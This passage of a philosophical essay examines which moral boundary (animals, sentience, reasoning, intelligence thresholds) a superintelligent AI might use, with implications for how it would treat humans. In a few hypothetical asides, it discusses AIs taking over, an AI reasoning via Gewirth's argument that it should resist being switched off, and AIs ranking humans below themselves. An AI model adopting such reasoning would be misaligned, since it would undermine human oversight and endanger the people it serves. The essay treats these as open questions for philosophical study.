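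In reply to someone else, the author gave a reason for not treating all classes alike. If AIs take over, humans will be the lesser creatures, so they have a special interest in how an AI thinks lesser creatures should be treated, but not in its views on art. This is a good reason to prefer "weaker beings" to a class chosen at random. It doesn't justify choosing "animals" specifically, because a Goomba, if it counts as a being, is a weaker being too.

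The commenter compared the argument to Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because they would gain an infinite reward if right and lose very little if wrong. A standard objection is that the same reasoning supports betting on any god, even a newly invented one, and different gods may demand different things. The commenter thought an "AI wager" would similarly support every ideology, however silly, since some AI might reward it.

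A calculation with invented numbers shows how far the comparison holds. Suppose an advocate assigns a total probability of 0.15 to classes that include farm animals and would make the AI's treatment of humans depend on how humans had treated those animals. She assigns the remaining 0.85 to other classes, such as video-game characters and beings that can do mathematics. She thinks ending factory farming would raise the chance of humans being treated well by 10 percentage points if the AI uses a class in the first group, and would make no difference otherwise.

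The overall effect is 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 0, or 1.5 percentage points. The video-game class shrinks the effect by taking up some of the probability, but it can't eliminate the effect, and it can't make it negative because saving pigs doesn't harm video-game characters. The number of absurd classes the commenter lists doesn't matter as long as they all share the same 0.85. If a new class deserves some of the advocate's 0.15, it weakens her argument further. For example, if only 0.05 were left for the classes that include farm animals, the effect would be half a percentage point.

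A rival class can cancel the argument's benefit only if, under that class, treating animals well makes AIs likely to treat humans worse. Another commenter on the post pointed out that veganism is compatible with pigs and chickens going extinct, provided nobody eats them before they do. Suppose an AI learned from the end of farming that the kindest thing to do with a dependent species is to let it die out, and then applied this lesson to humans. If this had a probability of 0.15 and lowered the chance of good treatment by 10 points, it would exactly cancel the 1.5-point benefit. At a probability of 0.05, it would reduce the benefit to 1 point. A class with a probability of 0.05 could still cancel the whole benefit if it lowered the chance of good treatment by 30 points.

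In Pascal's Wager, weighing rivals by their probability makes no difference, because any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite reward gives an infinite result. So a made-up god with a one in a trillion chance of existing counts for as much as the God of Pascal's church. The AI wager has finite stakes, so an unlikely class counts for less than a likely one, and the commenter can't defeat the wager just by inventing rivals.

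The wager is still weak, because its result depends on the 0.15 and the 10 points, and the advocate has no statistics for either. A critic who finds 0.001 more reasonable than 0.15 will get an overall effect of a hundredth of a percentage point. The 10 points are also the effect of ending factory farming altogether. One person who gives up bacon would contribute only a tiny fraction of that, so if she is thinking only of her own safety, the effect on her chances is probably too small to determine what she eats.

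## Test species and the capacity for pain as moral boundaries

Nobody has statistics on superintelligent AIs, so an advocate may prefer to argue about what AIs ought to do. That is a moral claim, so she needs a moral reason for where she draws the boundary. The most common reference classes are animals, humans, and beings that feel pain.

### What a moral boundary has to explain

A moral boundary has a principled basis if the property that marks it explains why the treatment of the beings inside it matters, rather than just picking out the right beings. Suppose a swimming pool keeps children under 1.2 metres out of the deep end because they can't stand on the bottom. If the only children that short one afternoon are a class from St Mary's school, a rule against St Mary's pupils would keep out the same children. But their school doesn't explain why they are in danger, and the rule would needlessly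 stop a tall teenager from St Mary's who came the next day and could stand on the bottom.

One way to test a moral boundary is to find a being that has one of two properties but not the other, and see which property the reason for concern follows. When the two properties are being an animal and being able to feel pain, concern seems to follow pain. Kicking a pig is wrong because it hurts the pig, while kicking a sponge, an animal without nerves, doesn't seem wrong in that way. If someone discovered that sponges could feel kicks, there would be a reason not to kick them, even though they had always been animals.

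### The argument from interests

In a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that the French had already discovered that black skin was no reason to abandon a person to a tormentor. He hoped people would one day see that the number of a creature's legs was no better a reason. He argued that animals mattered morally because they could suffer, whether or not they could reason or talk. Bentham still ate meat. He thought animals lost little by being eaten, since a butcher could kill them more quickly than nature would.

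The American philosopher Joel Feinberg explained in 1974 why such a capacity should matter. According to his interest principle, only beings that have or can have interests can have rights. A car needs petrol and oil, but running out is no misfortune for it. Someone who wrecks the car may wrong its owner, but nobody can act for the car's own "sake" because it has none.

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the philosopher Peter Singer tied having interests to the capacity to suffer. Kicking a stone along the road doesn't harm its interests because it has none, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being kicked because the kick would hurt. Singer's principle of equal consideration gives similar interests the same weight, whoever has them, but it doesn't require treating everyone alike. A slap that makes a baby cry may hardly bother a horse, so slapping the baby is worse. But if a harder blow hurts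 the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby, the two pains count equally.

Put together, the case for sentience looks like this.

1. If an act makes things go worse for a being, that is a reason against the act, for the being's own sake.
2. Pain makes things go worse for any being that feels it.
3. So there is a reason, for its own sake, not to hurt any being that can feel pain.
4. If nothing can go well or badly for a being, nobody can wrong it for its own sake.
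5. Things can go well or badly for a being only if some of its experiences can feel good or bad.
6. So nobody can wrong a being without such experiences for its own sake.

Steps 1 to 3 argue that sentience is enough for moral concern, and steps 4 to 6 argue that it is necessary. An advocate for pigs needs only steps 1 to 3, which are much harder to deny. Step 5 is the weak step, and Feinberg didn't quite hold it, because he based interests on desires and aims. A being that wanted things but felt nothing would be a problem for it.

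### Whether pain is "just as arbitrary"

The original critic's charge of arbitrariness fails as an objection to the moral claim, because being hurt is bad for whoever feels it. The critic can still ask why it matters that something is bad for someone, but explanations have to stop somewhere. A set of teaching notes on the philosopher Bernard Williams, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, treats the badness of suffering as a starting point in ethics. This starting point was not chosen to favour vegetarians, since people who eat meat also try to relieve their own pain. The reason to count a pig's pain would still hold even if everybody hoped that it didn't.

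But the charge still applies to an advocate who keeps saying "animals" when her reason is about pain. She may have no argument against eating mussels, for example, if they feel nothing. The charge also has some force when she claims that beings without feelings can't matter, because that claim depends on step 5. The argument from interests also doesn't provide a way to compare a hen's pain with a bee's. Two people who accept equal consideration can give the bee's pain very different weights, without much basis for defending either one.

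### Speciesism, and Williams's defence of it

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and Singer made it famous. Singer uses it to mean a bias towards the interests of one's own species. A surgeon who cared less about a patient's pain because she was a woman would be sexist, and Singer thinks that caring less about equal pain because the patient is a pig is the same sort of mistake. Rejecting speciesism doesn't require valuing a pig's life as much as a human's. Singer thinks killing a human is usually more serious because most humans are self-aware and make plans, not because of their species.

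Williams disagreed, first in a 2002 lecture at Princeton and then in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He denies that humans matter to the universe, since the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter. Humans do matter more to humans, which is unsurprising. Rescuers who hear that people are trapped in a burning building send every engine they have, without first asking how self-aware the people are.

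Williams then asks why self-awareness and rationality should count as morally relevant when being human doesn't. If they count because humans value them, then being human should count too, since humans also value that. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the argument again assumes that things can matter to the universe itself. He also sees a difference from racism and sexism. When racists had to defend themselves, they invented falsehoods about the intelligence of black people, but someone who says "it's a human being" usually offers no further reason and doesn't seem to need one. Williams admits that this difference doesn't prove that favoring humans isn't a prejudice.

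Oppressed people can also demand a justification from their oppressors, and animals can't. The Daily Princetonian's *finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002), a report of the lecture, gives this as Williams's reason for dismissing accusations of speciesism. This difference does show that humans have to act as trustees for animals, but it doesn't show that they may be biased trustees. A solicitor who manages money for a client in a coma has to be more careful with it than if the client were awake.

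### The superior aliens

Williams ends by imagining visitors from space. He thinks the ethics are easy if they attack, because people will defend themselves. He then imagines aliens who are kind but disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and who want to live closely with humans. Other aliens look pleasant and know from long experience how to run peaceful societies. They propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities.

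In Williams's hardest case, wise and fair-minded aliens decide that nothing in this part of the universe will get better until humans are gone. A human who rejects loyalty to the species might have to agree with them, since any reluctance she felt might be one more self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks that only one question would remain: "Which side are you on?" Those who resisted would appeal to loyalty to humanity, which he believes people already rely on whenever they put a human first because she is human.

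*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes Singer's reply that the right side is the one that does what is right. Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever decide to remove humanity, but he would accept the decision if removal really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. His position could be correct even though many people will find it chilling, and those who find it absurd may be relying on the loyalty to humanity that is in dispute.

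Williams has a related argument against caring equally about all suffering. He says that taking on every creature's pain at once would be an unendurable nightmare for an ideal observer, and that anyone guided by that experience would want to annihilate the planet. Singer replies that the observer would feel the pleasures as well. Grau doubts that pleasure would console any sane person who had taken on so much pain. However, a person can give weight to pain without feeling it. For example, a triage nurse decides who needs a doctor first, and would do it worse if she felt every patient's pain.

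The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, another critic whom Grau discusses, argues that species is an arbitrary matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines that half the people on Earth turn out to be made of silicon. Their friends probably wouldn't mind much, he argues, so species can't be what people care about. Grau answers that Williams means the everyday idea of a fellow human, not the biologist's, and that people would still apply it to their silicon friends. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* (Diamond, 2018) argues that critics have misunderstood Williams's essay.

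Grau's answer preserves the concept but has a drawback. If silicon people count as human because they talk, joke and grieve like everyone else, then being human seems to depend mostly on what one thinks and feels.

Another difficulty is that people don't admire every kind of loyalty. The teaching notes include the question of which group loyalties are acceptable, and Williams doesn't give a general answer. Loyalty to a group also doesn't usually justify hurting outsiders. A father may buy shoes for his own daughter before anyone else's, but he may not steal another girl's shoes. Williams accepts that concern for animals belongs to a humane outlook, and that opponents of speciesism often have a point about particular policies, so his defence does little to justify battery farming.

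Williams gives humans a reason to favour humans, which is that they can say "she's one of us". The bigger problem for an argument about AIs is that an AI that said this would be talking about another AI. Williams noted that no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species, but an articulate AI perhaps could appeal to its own kind, and his argument would seem to make its loyalty as respectable as anyone's. So even if "humans" is a good moral boundary for humans, his defence doesn't show that AIs ought to adopt it. Pain has an advantage here, since a burn is bad for the person burned regardless of who is considering it.

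Williams also discusses an argument from the American philosopher Robert Nozick that closely resembles the one about AI. Nozick reasoned that if humans may eat animals because humans are smarter, then visitors who were smarter than humans by the same margin could eat humans. Williams replies that a meat-eater might care about how much an animal understands rather than how much smarter humans are. Similarly, a theme park with a minimum height of 1.4 metres admits a man of average height even if other people in the queue are much taller. Under this reply, humans are safe only if the visitors would set the threshold where humans do.

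### The no-relevant-difference argument

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, offer a way to narrow the list of properties without first deciding which one matters. They argue that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, it must be because of some relevant difference between them, and that there could be AIs that don't differ from humans in any relevant respect. It follows that there could be AIs that deserve about as much consideration as humans do.

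Schwitzgebel and Garza deliberately keep the conclusion weak. They make no claim about any existing AI and don't specify what counts as a relevant difference, so people who care about pain and people who care about rationality can both accept the conclusion. In practice it works as a challenge, which they call the Difference Test. Anyone who favours one sort of being over another should be able to name a difference that justifies the preference, and if they can't, others may suspect bias.

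Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, and that a being's body, material and origin matter only through their effects on these. They describe a society in which some people have artificial brains that work just like natural ones, though neither these people nor their friends know it. If somebody found out, they say, it would be a cruel mistake to lower these people's moral status. They add that surgeons might one day replace a person's brain piece by piece with artificial parts that did the same job. If no single replacement took away her rights, she would still have them when her brain was wholly artificial.

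This limit removes "animals", "mammals", "multicellular beings" and "machines" from the critic's list, at least as basic moral boundaries. It also removes "humans" in the biologist's sense. Mathematical reasoning is a psychological property, as feeling pain is, so the limit leaves in both "beings that feel pain" and "beings that can do mathematics", and the argument does not settle the choice between them.

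Social properties are the loosest part of Schwitzgebel and Garza's account. They include parenthood, citizenship and community membership, which may again make room for some of the loyalty Williams appeals to. A family's relationship with its dog could give it duties to the dog that it doesn't have to a pig. But it is hard to see how that relationship could make the pig's pain matter less to a stranger who has met neither animal.

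The Difference Test also applies to how AIs treat humans. An AI that gave humans less consideration than it gave other AIs would have to name a relevant difference. Lower intelligence might be one, though the AI would have to defend that claim, while being made of flesh would not. The test also needs an agreed starting point. Schwitzgebel and Garza assume that humans have rights because few of their readers would deny it, but their argument gives an AI that does deny it no reason to change its mind.

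### When large numbers of beings feel pain

If an AI adopted sentience as its boundary, humans would be inside it, but so might many other beings. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) combine two claims they consider reasonable enough to take seriously. The first is that a being deserves concern in proportion to its capacity for conscious states such as pain and pleasure. The second is that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity.

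If each of the ten quintillion insects alive has a millionth of a human's capacity for pain, together they have as much as ten trillion humans would. There are about eight billion humans, so insects would outweigh them more than a thousand to one. On the same figures, if a runaway trolley will hit either a colony of ten million ants or your neighbour, the ants count for as much as ten neighbours. One of the two philosophers is tempted to conclude that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather change any principle that implies this.

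Machines could cause the same trouble if they felt pleasure more intensely than humans do. Nozick imagined "utility monsters" who get far more pleasure than anyone else from whatever they consume. Schwitzgebel and Garza give the example of a being that gets a hundred units of pleasure from each cookie when a human gets one. Under a simple rule of maximising pleasure, that being would get all the cookies, and an AI might be like this. Most philosophers reject the simple rule. But the example matters to an advocate who wants AIs to protect humans, because humans could be inside the moral boundary and still receive nothing.

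Nobody knows exactly which beings are sentient. In *The Edge of Sentience*, which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review, the philosopher Jonathan Birch recommends taking precautions for "sentience candidates". These are beings that have a realistic chance of being sentient and about which there is enough evidence to work out what might protect them. His list includes all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and lobsters. The reviewers object that "err on the side of caution" leaves open which error to avoid. A cautious official could ban a kind of fishing because the fish might suffer, or allow it because a ban might ruin fishermen without preventing any suffering.

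Doubts about whether a being can feel pain make little difference for pigs and hens, which are vertebrates, but matter far more for AIs. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) describe a fire in which rescuers save six robots and let five people die, and the robots turn out to have no experiences. But if the robots had been conscious, saving the people instead would have meant abandoning six beings who mattered just as much. Schwitzgebel and Garza would avoid the dilemma by not building AIs whose moral status is unclear.

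### Kammerer's case against sentience

Some philosophers think the focus on feelings is a mistake. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, grants that pain seems obviously bad because of how it feels. If an anaesthetic stops a patient from feeling anything, her brain may still enter states that resemble pain in other ways, and nobody worries much about them. People therefore treat feeling as a "magic bullet" that settles who matters, although they can't agree on what feeling is. Kammerer compares them to people who agreed to obey the will of God but disagreed about what God wanted.

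His argument begins with materialism, the view that minds consist entirely of ordinary physical processes. Conscious experience doesn't seem physical to the person who has it. So a materialist has to say either that consciousness of this sort doesn't exist, or that it exists but differs from how it seems. If it doesn't exist, it can't make anything good or bad. If it exists but differs from how it seems, we should be less sure that it is as important as it seems, because much of our confidence comes from looking inward at our own pains.

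In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung defends the orthodox view against this argument and against the argument that sentience can't matter so much morally because it has no precise boundary. Kammerer (2024) replies in *Sentientism still under threat* that the problem remains.

The worry about boundaries seems the weaker of the two. There is no exact day on which a child becomes an adult, but the difference between a toddler and an adult still matters. Kammerer's own argument is harder to dismiss. A defender of sentience can say that people may be wrong about what pain is but right that it is bad, just as a farmer who blames Zeus for the lightning can still be right that his barn is on fire. But the farmer's neighbours can see the fire, whereas they can't observe how his toothache feels. They can see him groan, lose sleep and ring the dentist. This is evidence that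 toothache is bad for him, but it may be bad because of what it does to him rather than how it feels.

Even if Kammerer is right, the pig still has a claim to moral concern. Kammerer maintains that ethics, including animal ethics, can survive without sentience, and he warns against replacing it with another property that neatly divides creatures into those that matter and those that don't. A pig still struggles to get away from whatever hurts it, but the advocate would no longer have a sharp line to draw between such creatures and the rest.

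### Agency without feeling

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that an AI might deserve moral concern either because it is conscious or because it has "robust agency", which roughly means pursuing goals with mental states such as beliefs, desires and plans. They claim only a realistic possibility that agency is enough and that some AIs will soon have it.

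In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which are programs that use a language model to store memories, form plans and act on them. Such programs have beliefs and desires on several leading theories of the mind, and a being's life goes better when it gets what it wants on several leading theories of wellbeing. Together, these theories imply that some existing programs can be well or badly off, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this could be true even if the programs aren't conscious. Their view fits Feinberg's interest principle rather well. In *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, Levy (2020) argues similarly that insects' mental states can help to ground moral standing even if they have no conscious feel.

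The usual reply is that wanting matters morally only if it involves some feeling. A chess program defends its queen, but people don't feel sorry for it when it loses the queen. Schwitzgebel and Garza assume that at least the potential for consciousness is necessary for human-like moral status. They point out that even theorists who base moral status on rationality normally have conscious reasoning in mind, and that a being that never had a conscious thought would not seem to qualify.

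Supporters of agency can answer that a chess program is too simple to be a fair example. They can also use a thought experiment about Vulcans, named after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. These Vulcans are conscious and have projects, but they never feel anything pleasant or unpleasant. Killing one to shorten a drive to work by an hour seems clearly wrong. If so, step 5 of the argument from interests is false as stated, because things can go badly for a being that never suffers. But the Vulcans are conscious, so the case doesn't show that a program with plans and no experiences would matter too.

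Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that some philosophers think consciousness is enough for moral status, some think it is necessary, and others deny both. Choosing between feeling and agency as the basis for moral status makes little difference for a pig, which feels pain and also wants things, such as to get out of its crate. The choice could matter a great deal for a language agent that has been making plans and is about to be switched off.

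## Test reasoning and mathematical ability as moral boundaries

The critic who asked why an AI shouldn't care about "beings who can do mathematics" was probably not recommending that class. But many philosophers have thought that the ability to reason gives a being its full moral importance, and mathematics is a demanding kind of reasoning. If they are right, the critic's example is close to a principled boundary that excludes pigs.

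### What mathematics could be a sign of

Skill at mathematics is a poor moral boundary by itself. A woman with dyscalculia, a learning disability that affects arithmetic, may struggle to split a restaurant bill that a pocket calculator could split. Nobody thinks the calculator matters more than she does, and unlike the calculator, she can make a promise and understand why she should keep it. Someone defending the critic's class would have to treat mathematical skill as a sign of a more important ability, such as understanding general rules and acting on them.

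AI systems have made this sign much less reliable. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had earned a gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Most adults couldn't solve any of the six, and newborn babies can't count. If moral concern depended on mathematical ability, the best AI systems would qualify more clearly than many humans.

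A high score on a reasoning or mathematics test doesn't show that a system understands promises or feels anything. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, observes that humans seem to exceed every other species in the richness of their feelings, in reasoning, and in achievements such as friendship and art. Philosophers have therefore never had to decide which of these matters most for ranking one species above another. They would have to decide if someone built an AI that reasoned as well as a human but felt hardly any pleasure or pain, and Schwitzgebel thinks the decision would probably take them more than a century.

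### Kant and the contractualists

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant divided beings into persons and things. Persons have reason, so they can ask whether they would be willing for everyone to act as they plan to, and then do what the answer requires. Kant held that nobody may treat a person merely as a tool, but that beings without reason have value only as means to something else. His reference class is rational beings rather than humans, so it would include a rational Martian or AI.

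Kant still condemned cruelty to animals, because he thought it makes people crueller to one another. But if a man found that kicking his dog made him gentler with his children, Kant's reason for sparing the dog would disappear. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to fix this problem in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). She argues that when people treat their own health and comfort as worth pursuing, they are valuing what is good for them as living creatures, and that things can be good for other animals too.

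Contractualists base morality on principles that people could agree on. According to T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject every set of principles that allowed it. A pig can't reject a principle, though Scanlon considers whether a trustee might object on its behalf. Peter Carruthers is stricter in *The Animals Issue* (1992). He imagines rational agents choosing shared rules to live by and argues that they would have no reason to give animals the same standing as themselves.

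Babies can't negotiate rules either. Carruthers answers that no sharp line separates babies from adults, so denying rights to some humans would invite abuse, and that most people would find such a rule too distressing to live with. These are good reasons for humans to protect babies. But an AI that could measure reasoning precisely might not fear such abuse or be distressed by what happened to human babies, so Carruthers's answer gives it little reason to protect them.

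### Gewirth's argument, step by step

The philosopher Alan Gewirth made a more ambitious attempt in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He tried to show that anyone who acts for a purpose must grant rights to everyone else who does, or contradict themselves. If his argument works, it would be useful for AI safety because it wouldn't depend on giving an AI kind goals. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) proposes using Gewirth's argument to restrain artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means artificial agents at least as rational and independent as humans.

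Suppose a woman is walking to the station to catch a train. Gewirth's argument would take her through these steps.

1. She is acting voluntarily for a purpose.
2. She therefore regards her purpose as good, in the sense that she thinks it is worth acting for.
3. She couldn't pursue this purpose, or almost any other, without some freedom and well-being. She won't catch many trains if someone locks her up or starves her.
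4. She must therefore regard her freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. She must therefore claim a right to them, which means holding that other people ought not to take them away.
6. Her ground for claiming this right is that she is an agent with purposes. Other agents have the same ground, so she must grant that they have the right too.
7. Every agent with purposes therefore has a right to freedom and well-being.

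The first two steps require no moral assumptions. "Good" means only that she values catching the train, and a burglar could call the contents of a safe good in the same sense. Gewirth calls the resulting rule the principle of generic consistency. It requires agents to respect other agents' freedom and well-being as well as their own, so it resembles the Golden Rule.

The standard objection is to step 5, which moves from "I need this" to "I have a right to this". Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something in order to act is quite different from being entitled to it. If two castaways have enough water for one, each needs it to do anything at all and so has a strong reason to fight for it. But neither has to think that the other is wrong to fight too.

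Gewirth would answer that a castaway who lets the man take the water has given up something she regards as necessary, which contradicts step 4. But she can try to stop him without claiming that he has a duty to stop. I think this defeats the argument as a proof. An AI could reason the same way about its own survival and conclude that it should resist being switched off and expect humans to resist being killed, but it would not yet have a reason to respect their resistance.

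Kornai wants researchers to translate Gewirth's argument into formal logic and have a computer check it. He does not claim that it is already a proof. Translating and checking it would be a large task. When mathematicians did this for a 255-page proof about finite groups, it took fifteen people six years, though many worked part-time. Gewirth's argument is 380 pages of ordinary English, in which words such as "good" and "right" can change meaning from one step to the next.

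Kornai hopes that a formal proof would bind AIs as firmly as mathematics does. No AI can square the circle with a ruler and compass, whatever its goals or intelligence. But the comparison fails because an AI could still kill someone who has a right to live. A perfect proof would show only that the killer was being inconsistent, and Kornai admits that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild". People seem to cope with it when they eat cheesecake they know they shouldn't. Kornai replies that consistent AIs might outcompete the others and restrain them, but he calls this speculative, and it depends on a theorem that he hopes someone will prove.

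An AI that accepted the principle would also have to recognise humans as agents. Kornai asks what would stop it from declaring that humans fall below the required level, much as people have called their enemies subhuman. He suggests building agent recognition deep into AIs, or proving that any rational agent must treat doubtful cases as agents.

Kornai also suggests that humans should behave better, because a higher intelligence would have little reason to look favourably on a species that treats its own members so badly. His example is preventable famines, and he says that animal rights are "the least of it". He shares the advocate's worry about how an AI will judge human conduct, but thinks that how humans treat one another matters more than how they treat animals.

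### Humans who cannot reason at that level

Every view that bases moral importance on reasoning faces the argument from species overlap, which philosophers also call the argument from marginal cases. The defender in the original exchange used a version of it by pointing out that infants and people in comas can't do mathematics.

1. Any standard of reasoning high enough to exclude all pigs also excludes some humans, such as newborn babies and people with very severe cognitive disabilities.
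2. If a being must meet that standard to deserve full moral concern, those humans don't deserve it.
3. But they do deserve it.
4. So a being doesn't have to meet that standard to deserve full moral concern.

The argument is very effective against people who accept step 3, as nearly everyone does. It works less well on an AI. Someone who is sure that pigs don't matter could avoid contradiction by denying step 3 and concluding that the babies don't matter either. Few humans will do that, because they love babies, but an AI without that attachment might find it the simpler solution.

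The philosopher Carl Cohen gave a well-known reply in a 1986 article defending experiments on animals. He argued that individual humans don't have to pass a test of moral judgement to have rights, because humans are the kind of being that can make moral judgements and rights belong to everyone of that kind. On his view, this includes people who can't make such judgements because of age or disability.

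Nobis (2004), in *Carl Cohen’s ‘Kind’ Arguments For Animal Rights and Against Human Rights*, objects that this reasoning seems to imply that a student who fails every test still passes the course if her classmates are passing, and that anyone who enters a prison is a convicted criminal.

Nobis also argues that Cohen's strategy implies both that animals have rights and that humans don't. This could happen because every human belongs to more than one kind. Humans are primates, and most species of primate can't make moral judgements, so a human judged as a primate might have no rights. Pigs and humans are both sentient beings, and some sentient beings can make moral judgements, so a pig judged as a sentient being might have rights. Cohen therefore needs a reason for choosing the kind "human". This is the same objection the original critic made to "other animals", and it is just as strong here.

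### Kagan on what a being could have been

Shelly Kagan offers a different reply in *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016). He uses "person" to mean a being that is self-conscious and at least minimally rational. Some humans aren't persons in this sense and can't become persons, but could have been if they had developed differently. Kagan calls them modal persons and suggests that their interests count for more than those of an animal with similar mental abilities, such as a pig, because the animal could never have been a person.

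Kagan tries to explain, without appealing to species membership, why people care so much about severely disabled humans. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer replies that Kagan has misunderstood both his argument against speciesism and the principle of equal consideration.

McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, calls Kagan's arguments the best defence so far of the moral significance of being human, but is not convinced. His first objection is that Kagan's view protects very few of the people it was designed for, because almost none of them could have been persons. McMahan thinks each of us is essentially a mind with the capacity for consciousness, so a body that never had this capacity was never anyone who could have become a person. This rules out babies born without most of their brain. He argues that most people with severe cognitive disabilities could not have been persons either, because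 they usually lost the physical basis for personhood before they first became conscious. He acknowledges that his account of identity is controversial.

McMahan's second objection doesn't depend on that account. Kagan's official definition of a modal person leaves out beings that can still become persons. A healthy newborn is therefore not a modal person, but a baby born without most of its brain is, and McMahan cannot believe that the second baby has the higher status. Kagan could widen the definition to include potential persons, but then a late foetus might count for more than a severely disabled adult, which most people would also find hard to accept.

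A wider definition also covers dogs. McMahan imagines a gene treatment that makes a dog's brain grow new tissue, so that the dog gradually becomes a person over several years, much as a child does. If such a treatment is possible, dogs have the potential to become persons. A baby's potential comes from within and the dog's comes from the treatment, which McMahan thinks is only a difference of degree. He also thinks it would be arbitrary for Kagan to keep the narrow definition just to avoid these results.

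Two other papers question whether Kagan can explain why it matters what a being could have been. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* expresses doubt that any support can be found for his view beyond intuitions about cases, and *Moral Status, Luck, and Modal Capacities* (2021) argues that the most natural way of justifying the view faces important challenges.

Potential would be an even stranger basis for ranking software. An engineer can add memory to a program or train it further in an afternoon, so even a very simple program might count as a potential person. Humans could be in the same position as dogs if an AI reserved its full concern for beings as clever as itself. Humans would qualify only if the AI counted what they might become after some future enhancement, and then it would probably have to count dogs too.

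### A third as intelligent as the judge

The critic's list of classes included beings at least a third as intelligent as humans. A cut-off like this depends on who is judging. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pigs score 10 on an intelligence scale and humans score 40. The table shows what happens when AIs with different scores each set the cut-off at a third of their own score.

| AI's score | Its bar | Pigs (10) | Humans (40) |
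|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8 | Included | Included |
| 100 | 33.3 | Excluded | Included |
| 150 | 50 | Excluded | Excluded |

Humans applying the same rule would set the bar at 13.3 and exclude pigs, so they could hardly object that the AI scoring 150 had used a different principle. An AI that started at 100 and improved itself would stop protecting humans once it passed 120, even though the humans hadn't changed. If individual humans scored from 30 to 50, some of them would fall below the bar set by the AI scoring 100.

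The rule also needs a scale on which "a third" is meaningful. Ten metres is a third of thirty metres, but a day at 10°C isn't a third as hot as a day at 30°C, because 0°C isn't the absence of heat. IQ scores have the same problem because they show how someone compares with other people who took the test, so someone with an IQ of 150 isn't one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100.

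A fixed minimum avoids the problem of the moving judge. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls suggests that equality rests on a "range property". All points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are nearer the centre. Similarly, people differ in their capacity to form a view of what is good for them and to have a sense of justice, but Rawls thinks everyone who has this capacity to a minimum degree is owed equal justice.

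The purpose of a threshold can sometimes explain why differences in ability matter so much at the line and not at all above it. A driving test is meant to keep dangerous drivers off the road, so everyone who can drive safely gets the same licence. For moral status, the line might be the ability to make and keep agreements, since a promise binds a slow thinker as much as a genius. This gives an AI a reason to put the bar below ordinary adult humans, but it leaves out pigs and babies, so Rawls's suggestion doesn't solve the problem of species overlap.

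The essay *Moral Value for Sentient Animals* gives a more practical reason for drawing the line at species that can reason in a sophisticated way. If people give such a species some moral weight but much less than their own, it will eventually use weapons of mass destruction to object, which pigs can't do. The essay admits that this is a rather uncouth argument from might. The argument would give an AI no reason to spare humans once they are too weak to threaten it.

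### When the judge can see finer differences

Kagan holds that moral status comes in degrees and generally rises with mental ability. This seems to imply that a person with a poor memory counts for slightly less than a person with a good one. *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* (Ouyang, 2024) examines Kagan's main way of avoiding this result. Kagan proposes that moral rules have to suit the limited minds that will use them, and humans can't reliably work with more than a few levels of status. There would therefore be only a few levels, and all ordinary adults would share the same one. Kagan regards this as literally true, rather than as a convenient simplification.

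Ouyang replies with a story about an alien that can work with more than 100,000 levels of status. The alien meets two men, Luka and Peter, who have equal status under the human rules. It detects that Peter's mind is slightly better, and gives him a status of 1.1 and Luka a status of 1. Suppose a doctor can save only one of them, and continued life would be worth 1.05 units to Luka and 1 unit to Peter. She should save Luka under the human rules, but Peter under the alien's, which multiply the value of his life by his status to get 1.1 units. If Kagan is right, both sets of rules are literally true, which Ouyang finds implausible.

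A superintelligent AI could easily be like the alien. If moral status depends on how many levels the judge can handle, humans are equal to one another only as long as humans are the judges.

Ouyang also challenges Kagan's reason for ranking humans above animals. Kagan argues that if animals had equal status, fairness would require people to spend most of their resources on improving animals' lives, which he thinks is absurd. Ouyang compares this to a Chinese emperor being asked to give most of his wealth to ordinary people. The emperor would have found the request absurd too, but powerful people tend to confuse what is right with what suits them. The same would apply to an AI that found it absurd to spend most of its computing power on humans.

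### Whether superior beings could have higher status

If reasoning gives humans a higher moral status than pigs, a being that reasons far better than humans might have a higher status than humans. Allen Buchanan doubts this in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He treats personhood as a threshold and thinks it is hard to say what a higher status would be. Jeff McMahan takes the possibility more seriously in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, published the same year.

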